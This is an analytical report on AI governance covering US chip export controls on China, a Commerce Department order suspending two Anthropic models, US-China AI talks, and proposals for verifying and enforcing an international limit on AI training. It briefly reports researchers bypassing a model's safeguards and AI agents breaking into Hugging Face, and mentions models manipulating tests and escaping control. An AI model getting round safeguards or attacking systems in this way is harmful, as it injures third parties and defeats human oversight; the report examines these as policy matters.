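The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a rule of 15 January, sets the terms for selling advanced chips to China. Total shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to American customers, and sales to China must not delay American orders. Buyers must screen remote users, and the chips may not go to military users. An independent laboratory in the United States must test each shipment, so chips made in Taiwan first enter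 the United States and incur a 25% import tariff. This lets the government collect its share of the sales without taxing an export. None of the conditions concerns how safely a buyer trains or tests its AI models.

A House committee published the results in November 2026. Báo Quảng Ninh's *Mỹ chưa cần siết thêm hạn chế xuất khẩu chip Nvidia* (2026) reports that by 11 May the department had approved 21 licences for 879,868 chips, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that companies had requested. More than 30% of the approved chips were for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, all now on a Pentagon list of companies with alleged links to the Chinese military. According to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*, only Tencent was on the list when the department approved the sales. Alibaba received permission for 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 chips it wanted,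 the article adds, so the review did restrict sales.

Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) reports that none of the approved chips had reached buyers by May and very few had by July. China was restricting imports to help its own chipmakers, and around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Nvidia still sold $2.4 billion of licensed products to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended on 25 October. A 25% share of that would be $600 million, three times the 2025 budget of the bureau that enforces the controls.

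Nvidia announced on 17 November that it had stopped the shipments but did not explain why. The policy remained in place, and three days later Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saw no need for further limits on older chips.

### The order against Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic, an American developer. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known use of these powers against a particular frontier model. On 9 June Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public, with strong safeguards against its use for hacking, and Mythos 5 to selected cyber defenders, with fewer safeguards. Both use the same underlying model.

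The US government's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on 12 June. Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, citing a copy seen by Bloomberg, reports that the order required a licence before any foreign national anywhere could use two of the company's models, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The order did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirms that they covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not mention.

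According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. Anthropic says its tests showed that weaker models could find the same flaws, so it considered the order disproportionate. The government has not published its reasons. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, but the report came from a single source, and Anthropic says officials never raised this concern.

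The department let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted all the restrictions on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also promised the government earlier access to future models and computing power for research.

The order's legal basis was weak. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that one of the two provisions in the letter concerns military intelligence in specific countries such as China and Russia, while the order covered foreigners from every country. BIS had also advised for years that remote use of software was not an export. A customer sued, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its powers. Christopher Padilla, a former export control official under George W. Bush, welcomed the settlement but criticised "ad hoc, transactional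 policymaking", according to Paubox's *Commerce Department lifts export controls on two Anthropic AI models*.

No other government action against a frontier developer has been as fast or as severe. The models were off the market three days after their release, while the European Commission has never used its clear legal power to order a recall. But Anthropic had broken no published rule, so the order was more like an emergency recall than a punishment. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in the July break-ins, there was an actual victim, yet the Commerce Department is not known to have issued a similar order, and federal subpoenas took three months. Possible foreign access to a dangerous model seems to have alarmed officials more than an American company's loss of control over one. The developers' own pauses after July may also have made an order seem less urgent.

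### China's position and its counter-measures

China regards the controls as an attempt to hold back its economy. After the November 2026 rule, a foreign ministry spokesman called them "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to India TV News' *China calls new US semiconductor restrictions 'economic coercion' ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*. American documents partly support this view. The January 2026 rule refers to "the need to maintain the United States' technological superiority", and Squire Patton Boggs says the 2024 rules were meant to delay China's development of advanced AI. American officials reply that advanced chips have military uses and that China's largest technology companies may share their chips with the army.

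China complained to the World Trade Organization in December 2022, but the security exception and the empty Appellate Body left it little hope of an enforceable ruling. It has responded more effectively with export controls of its own. In December 2024, just after BIS tightened the chip rules, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. In October 2025 it greatly expanded its controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, and demanded compliance from foreign producers that use Chinese materials. That demand resembles the American rule on foreign-made goods, a kind of rule China objects to when it is harmed.

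Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed a truce later that month, and China suspended these measures. In return, the United States held back new technology restrictions under what The Business Times describes as a tacit understanding. It also suspended a September 2025 rule that had extended the Entity List to affiliates of listed companies (Federal Register, 2025). China could thus bargain over American enforcement. The November 2026 rule strained the arrangement, and China threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted (The Straits Times, *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*).

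China has also prepared for a longer dispute. The Straits Times' *How China has expanded its economic toolkit during its trade truce* (2026) lists guidance requiring state-funded data centres to use Chinese AI chips, and April 2026 regulations that authorise action against foreign states for "unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction". A data centre in Singapore could then face American penalties for serving a Chinese customer and Chinese penalties for refusing.

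### A shared norm or one state's policy

One reading of the controls is that they prove high security stakes produce vigorous enforcement even without an international monitor. The United States fears what a rival could do with advanced AI, so it pays for investigations, prosecutes smugglers and gives up sales. Customs officers, prosecutors and exporters supply the information, so it does not need an inspectorate. On this reading, the H200 decision can be seen as an adjustment, since the chip was by then two generations old and Blackwell chips remained off limits.

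A less favourable reading is that security stakes produce enforcement only against rivals, and that governments will relax it if they are offered enough in return. The rules limit what Chinese companies may buy or rent, but not what American companies may build with the same chips. Even the order against Anthropic restricted foreigners, not Americans' use of the model. The administration has also relaxed restrictions in exchange for revenue and minerals. A government enforcing a norm against dangerous AI would have little reason to let a company buy the chips needed to build it by paying 25% more.

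The evidence better fits the less favourable reading, although high stakes probably explain why the United States prosecutes smugglers at all. The policy's dependence on China's minerals also resembles the leniency governments show when sanctions would endanger a valuable relationship. Singapore and Malaysia have tightened their checks on chip shipments, but they had strong commercial reasons to satisfy the United States, so this is poor evidence that they share its aims.

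Export controls could in principle enforce a rule that applied to every country. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, proposes in Persuasion that countries jointly ban superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, and use export controls and sanctions against any state that tries to build it. He points out that a few companies in the United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands dominate the supply of advanced chips. But China has seen these controls used to keep it behind, and would need a reason to believe that a new agreement had a different purpose. The longer the controls last, the more reason China also has to make its own chips. If it succeeds, the United States and its allies will have used up much of their leverage on commercial and military rivalry before there is a shared limit to enforce.

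## Agreements between states on frontier AI

No treaty limits how powerful an AI model a state or company may train. Governments have made agreements about human rights and AI, scientific advice, human control of nuclear weapons and the reporting of AI incidents, but none of these has inspectors or penalties. Researchers have drafted a treaty that would limit training and have studied how states could verify compliance. They disagree about whether the United States and China would keep such a treaty without the threat of force.

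### What governments have agreed so far

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened a binding convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the EU signed it on the first day. Parties must ensure that public authorities respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI, and each party decides how to pursue the same aims for private companies. Parties need not apply the convention to activities that protect national security. It excludes national defence and most research on systems not yet in use, so it hardly affects the training of frontier models.

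A person who loses a benefit because of a biased system may notice the harm and complain in their own country, and the convention requires members to provide remedies. Other governments learn about a member's conduct mainly from its own reports. If they think it has broken the convention, they can negotiate with it or raise the matter at a conference of members, but the convention provides no penalty.

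In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly dialogue among governments. The panel summarises research on AI without recommending policies, and both exclude military uses. Neither imposes a duty that a government could breach. The panel has no right to inspect a model or a data centre, but it might affect enforcement if its reports persuade governments that a dangerous training run would harm them too.

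Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima in November 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. A breach would be hidden in the software of a country's most secret military systems, which it would not let the other inspect. The leaders named nobody to check compliance or respond to a breach. The promise is believable mainly because neither government has an obvious reason to give up human control, so it probably requires little change from either.

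### The US-China dialogue and incident channel

*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the two countries held their first dialogue on AI under Donald Trump's current presidency in September 2026, around the time of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. Both governments then issued statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), promising another exchange in November and a direct channel for AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

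The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If a runaway American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company's systems, Chinese officials might mistake the breach for a deliberate attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who says it is unclear how either government would reassure the other in such a case.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the American broadcaster VOA that both governments would first need rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on when an incident is serious enough to report to the other country.

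If one government knew of an incident and said nothing, the other government would probably find out only if the agent reached its systems and left evidence of its origin. In the attack on Hugging Face, only OpenAI had the records that linked the intrusion to its agents. A government might also say nothing because the company had not told it about the incident, and the other government could not easily distinguish this from deliberate silence. It would probably do no more than complain or stop sending alerts itself.

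This may not matter for incidents that look like attacks, because a government has a strong reason to explain them before the other side retaliates. It has much less reason to report an incident that nobody abroad has noticed, especially if the report would reveal a weakness in its most advanced models. The channel is therefore likely to work best for incidents that governments would report without enforcement.

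The November round produced more promises. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had expected the United States and China to share methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Two days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. After the meeting on 19 November, the Chinese government announced greater cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough.

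The next day Trump said that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI. He had previously argued that regulation would help China win the race. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of the guardrails' content, timetable or application. States cannot break a norm that has no content, so the announcement shows only that Trump has become more willing to discuss limits.

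### How states could check a limit on training

Most proposals would limit how many operations anyone may use to train a model. To check such a limit, inspectors need to know where the chips are and what they have been used for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how well various methods would work against a state willing to spend billions of dollars on cheating, which is a harder problem than regulating a company.

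The simplest method is a register of chips. Each country declares its data centres and the chips in them, and inspectors visit to count a random sample. Cameras and controls at the entrances show whether any chips leave. New chips are easier to register than old ones. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could follow each one from the factory to its data centre.

Counting chips does not show how their owners use them. Scher and Thiergart propose that a data centre record its work and that inspectors confirm as much of the record as they can. The data centre would then show that too little time is left over for a forbidden training run.

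For example, an H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, so a run of 10²⁴ operations takes about 700,000 chip-hours. A data centre with 1,000 of these chips has 720,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month, enough for one such run. If inspectors confirm that 90% of that time went to permitted work, 72,000 chip-hours a month are left, and the same run would take almost ten months, which gives inspectors longer to notice it.

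To confirm how the chips were used, inspectors could repeat part of a declared job and compare the results. A secure processor beside each chip could also save samples of the chip's memory. Inspectors could limit the data links between groups of chips so that the chips can run models to answer users' questions but cannot efficiently train a large model together.

Inspectors could interview staff, who may know about work that the records omit, and governments could protect and reward whistleblowers. Intelligence agencies could look for undeclared sites. *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, a 2024 paper by Wasil and colleagues, divides ten methods into those that need little or no cooperation from the suspected country, those that need its permission, and those that depend on rules about hardware.

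| Method | What it can establish | Access required | Readiness in Scher and Thiergart's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register and inspection | Where declared chips are | Entry to data centres | Possible now |
| Location signals from chips | Roughly where a chip is | New or modified chips | At least two years away |
| Secure processor beside each chip | What the chip is doing | Temporary access to the chips | Up to two years to develop, then time to produce and fit |
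| Repeating part of a declared job | Whether the record of that job is true | A data centre that both sides trust | Not ready |
| Limits on data links | That chips cannot efficiently train a large model together | Physical access, but not to code | Needs small changes to existing technology |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Many kinds of claim | Access to staff and legal protection | Likely to be effective, with strong precedents |
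| Satellites and other intelligence | Possible undeclared sites | Little or none | Available, but should not be the main safeguard |

The estimates date from 2024, and most of the methods that Scher and Thiergart describe needed years of research. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published on 24 November 2026, Shih, Song and colleagues still find that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research and testing. The American, Chinese and European researchers divide the mechanisms into those based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. They also suggest that the US and China develop methods in ways both can trust. Otherwise, a government might suspect that a device designed only by its rival could secretly spy on it.

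Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access can often replace technology that does not exist yet. A treaty could therefore begin before that technology is ready, but inspectors would need to enter the places where companies and armed forces keep their secrets. Methods that reveal less would take longer to develop. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) concludes that, if governments prepare early, checking AI chips need be no harder than problems nuclear inspectors have already handled. Among other preparations, it recommends building an incomplete system that governments could quickly extend once they wanted a treaty.

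Self-reporting is the easiest system for governments to accept, but *Verification of frontier AI* (2025), a brief from a UN advisory board, warns that it cannot replace outside checks. A company's own records are still useful because they give inspectors a declaration to check.

### The enforcement breaking point

As training becomes more efficient, developers need less compute to reach a given capability. A treaty that aims to prevent that capability must then lower its compute limit, so more data centres can exceed it. Koopmanschap and Barten call the limit at which a policy stops working its "enforcement breaking point".

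They apply this idea to three tasks: controlling the chips in monitored data centres, tracking new chips, and finding undeclared existing chips. Controlling monitored chips becomes more expensive as the limit falls, but inspectors can still watch each chip and, if necessary, have the power cut off. Tracking new chips should also remain possible for years because so few companies make the chips and the equipment to produce them. Finding undeclared chips is likely to fail first, because small sites are harder to find and there are far more of them.

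Suppose training a dangerous model takes 10,000 H100 chips today, and better methods reduce the requirement by two thirds each year. After a little over four years, 100 chips would be enough. According to 2023 estimates cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, the world had 335 to 1,325 data centres large enough for 10,000 H100s, and 10,000 to 30,000 large enough for 100. Inspectors would therefore have about 8 to 90 times as many sites to watch. Many of these data centres contain no AI chips, but inspectors would have to confirm which ones.

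The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons averaged about 320 inspections a year up to 2014. At that pace, inspectors could visit each of the larger sites once every one to four years, but would need more than 30 years to visit 10,000 smaller ones.

Breaches would also become harder to punish. A few large companies own most of the biggest data centres, and their governments know whom to question. Thousands of smaller sites would belong to universities and businesses in many countries, and some of those countries' governments are unwilling or unable to act against them. Known breaches might therefore draw a response less often, even if detection remained good.

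Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate of what satellites can find is based on one analysis of public images, and intelligence agencies may do better. They also found that published sources link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. This would give inspectors a good start, although knowing a chip's owner does not always reveal its location.

### Penalties in the draft treaty

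*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. The ban would start at a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Developers had already exceeded the draft's limit when it appeared. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, for example, used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. The draft would also bar anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

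The draft also restricts research that could produce superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify. These restrictions would slow the fall in compute needs. But research is harder to monitor than chips, and the draft relies partly on interviews and whistleblowers to track it.

The United States and China would lead the treaty through an Executive Council, which could later admit other members. Countries that joined could receive security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Countries that refused to cooperate could face restrictions on chips and chip-making equipment, economic sanctions and visa bans. If these measures failed, the treaty's members would disrupt the dangerous AI development directly.

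These penalties are aimed mainly at countries other than China and the United States, the two that matter most. Together they could punish a third country severely, but neither would vote in the Council to punish itself. The permanent members of the UN Security Council have the same protection. If China or the United States broke the treaty, the other could impose its own sanctions or resume training. Because the two countries do not trust each other, the draft supports independent checks by both. These checks improve detection, but punishment would still depend on one country retaliating against the other.

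Third countries are still a serious concern. The draft estimates that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone, and that the next country would catch up in a couple of years if the United States and China paused together without enforcing the limit elsewhere.

*Governing dual-use technologies*, by Wasil and colleagues, compares earlier agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and on exports. It stresses strong verification, a workable balance of power between countries, incentives to join, rules that can adapt to new technology, and effective enforcement. The draft largely follows these lessons. The Council gives the strongest states a leading role, members receive benefits, and the treaty's limits can change. Enforcement is the weakest part of the draft, but it was also weak in most of the agreements the paper covers. The comparison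 is more useful for identifying what negotiators need to provide than for working out how to make a great power accept a penalty.

### Leaving the treaty

A state that wants to escape a limit may be able to leave lawfully instead of cheating. Finke studied how an agreement to limit frontier AI should end, and found that none of the eight earlier arrangements he surveyed sets conditions under which the whole treaty lapses. Most say only how a member may withdraw.

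He recommends a five-year limit. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising it, covering AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the treaty for two years or let it end. A member could leave earlier, on four months' notice, if extraordinary events justified it.

Finke bases the four-month notice period for withdrawal on the fastest that a frontier data centre has been built, so that members would have time to leave and stay ahead if a country outside the treaty started to build one. Four months is shorter than most notice periods, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in another study.

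A short notice period for withdrawal would leave little time for enforcement. The American withdrawal from the INF Treaty took five years, and Iran's latest referral to the Security Council took fifteen months. Unless members had agreed on their response in advance, a state could announce its departure and be free of the limit before the others decided what to do. A longer period would give them more time, but a state that feared falling behind might refuse to sign or might cheat.

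Finke accepts this risk because he assumes that some capable countries will stay outside the treaty. If every country able to build frontier AI joined, he would recommend having no withdrawal clause. He acknowledges that a fixed end date may also weaken the limit's effect before it ends, because companies that expect the limit to lapse can spend its last years preparing to expand.

### Whether a pact would need force

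Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote in *Time* in 2023 that countries should be willing to destroy a "rogue datacenter by airstrike" if a country outside an agreement built a large computing cluster. If an unsafe superintelligence would kill everyone, as he believes, even a war between nations would be less dangerous than letting someone build one.

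The nuclear record suggests that Yudkowsky's proposed threat to bomb data centres would be credible against a weak state like Iraq, but not against one that can retaliate as severely as North Korea. Neither the United States nor China, the two leading AI powers, could bomb the other's data centres without risking nuclear war, so they would need some other reason to restrain themselves. Using force might also end inspections, as it largely did in Iran, and so deprive the treaty of its best source of information.

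*The Manhattan Trap*, a 2025 paper by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating if, as its supporters usually assume, the winner would gain a decisive military advantage. A rival that expected to lose might attack first, and the winner might lose control of its own system. Each state would therefore prefer that both hold back, and would race mainly out of fear that the other was racing. On this view, a pact needs to reassure each state that the other is holding back more than it needs to punish violations.

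The argument depends on how governments judge the danger. Let restraint by both be worth 4 to each state, and a race 1. A state that holds back while the other races gets 0. If racing alone is worth only 2, because the racer may lose control, a state that puts the chance of its rival's restraint at *p* should hold back when

4*p* > 2*p* + (1 − *p*),

or when *p* is above one third. Modest confidence is enough. But if a government believes it can control the system and values racing alone at 6, it will race whatever its rival does, and reassurance cannot change that. If it also expected to lose 3 through detection and punishment, racing alone would be worth 3, and restraint would pay once *p* was above one half.

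War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* reaches a similar conclusion about a pact in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance. Both countries gain from the warning if neither expects a small lead to give it a lasting monopoly, but secrecy becomes more attractive if a large enough lead would bring a decisive advantage.

American officials have not talked as if restraint were clearly in their interest. When asked whether the United States would pause if the risks became intolerable, Vice President JD Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* quotes his answer as a reason to develop better verification. The answer is consistent with Katzke and Futerman's account, since Vance's stated worry was China's conduct. It is also consistent with the US government simply wanting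 to win, and there is some support for that reading in the US policy of restricting China's access to chips while expanding American computing.

In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues that the two countries could cooperate without trust if each were confident that the other was constrained. They would agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI doing much more of the work of AI research or models trying harder to manipulate their tests. If these signs appeared faster than safeguards improved, companies would have to slow or pause certain work. Verification would never be perfect, but it could make cheating easy enough to detect, and its consequences serious enough, that compliance became the better choice.

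In the example above, her proposal would raise both *p* and the expected loss from cheating, though the rise in *p* is more plausible. Chip registers and inspections could give each side better evidence about the other's computing, but most of her warning signs appear inside companies, where outside evaluators would need close access.

Wagman used to chair the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, whose lists work because banks often save money by leaving a listed country. Chip makers and cloud companies, by contrast, would lose money by abandoning a large customer, so governments would have to order them to do it. So although confidence in constraint may replace trust, it does not yet provide a penalty that either power would fear.

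### Military secrecy and domestic politics

Deeks expects rules on AI for national security to develop as cyber norms did, without a binding treaty. The existing agreements support her prediction. The Council of Europe's convention and the UN bodies leave out military or security uses, and the US-China channel has no known investigators. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times, thinks an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

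Her prediction is less certain for limits on training. Inspectors can count chips but not cyber weapons, so governments could verify a limit on large training runs while refusing to reveal how their armed forces use the resulting models. They might still reject the limit because it would also restrict the models available to those forces.

Even a government that wants to keep a treaty must enforce it on its own companies. In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Angela Huyue Zhang argues that China's AI rules look strict but mostly signal support for the industry and offer the public little protection. She warns that this leniency could delay action until accidents happen. If Chinese officials were as lenient in enforcing a treaty's limit on AI training, China could breach the treaty without its leaders deciding to cheat.

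China's divided bureaucracy makes a single treaty with the United States less likely. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* lists at least eight Chinese ministries, agencies and other bodies with an interest in AI, but finds none with clear authority to evaluate the risks of frontier models. Instead of a single treaty, it expects a flexible set of arrangements, including links between technical experts, to emerge over at least one to two years.

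China's leniency toward AI companies may reflect its priorities more than its ability to control them. Chinese authorities closed illegal CFC plants within weeks of public exposure, although those plants were small workshops that mattered little to the country's technological ambitions. If Xi decided that a training limit protected China, officials would have much stronger reasons to enforce it than they have to enforce the present rules.

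American politics could undermine a treaty because the government wants its companies to stay ahead and those companies can lobby against penalties. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how the United States and China would verify each other's domestic enforcement. Inspecting AI chips directly would provide better evidence than a list of fines, because a government could punish minor offenders while sparing its leading company.

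Domestic politics can also favour restraint. KJZZ reports that in the November midterm elections, American voters from both parties opposed unrestricted growth in data centres. Their complaints were largely about noise and pollution, so they might welcome fewer data centres without supporting foreign inspectors in the ones that remain.
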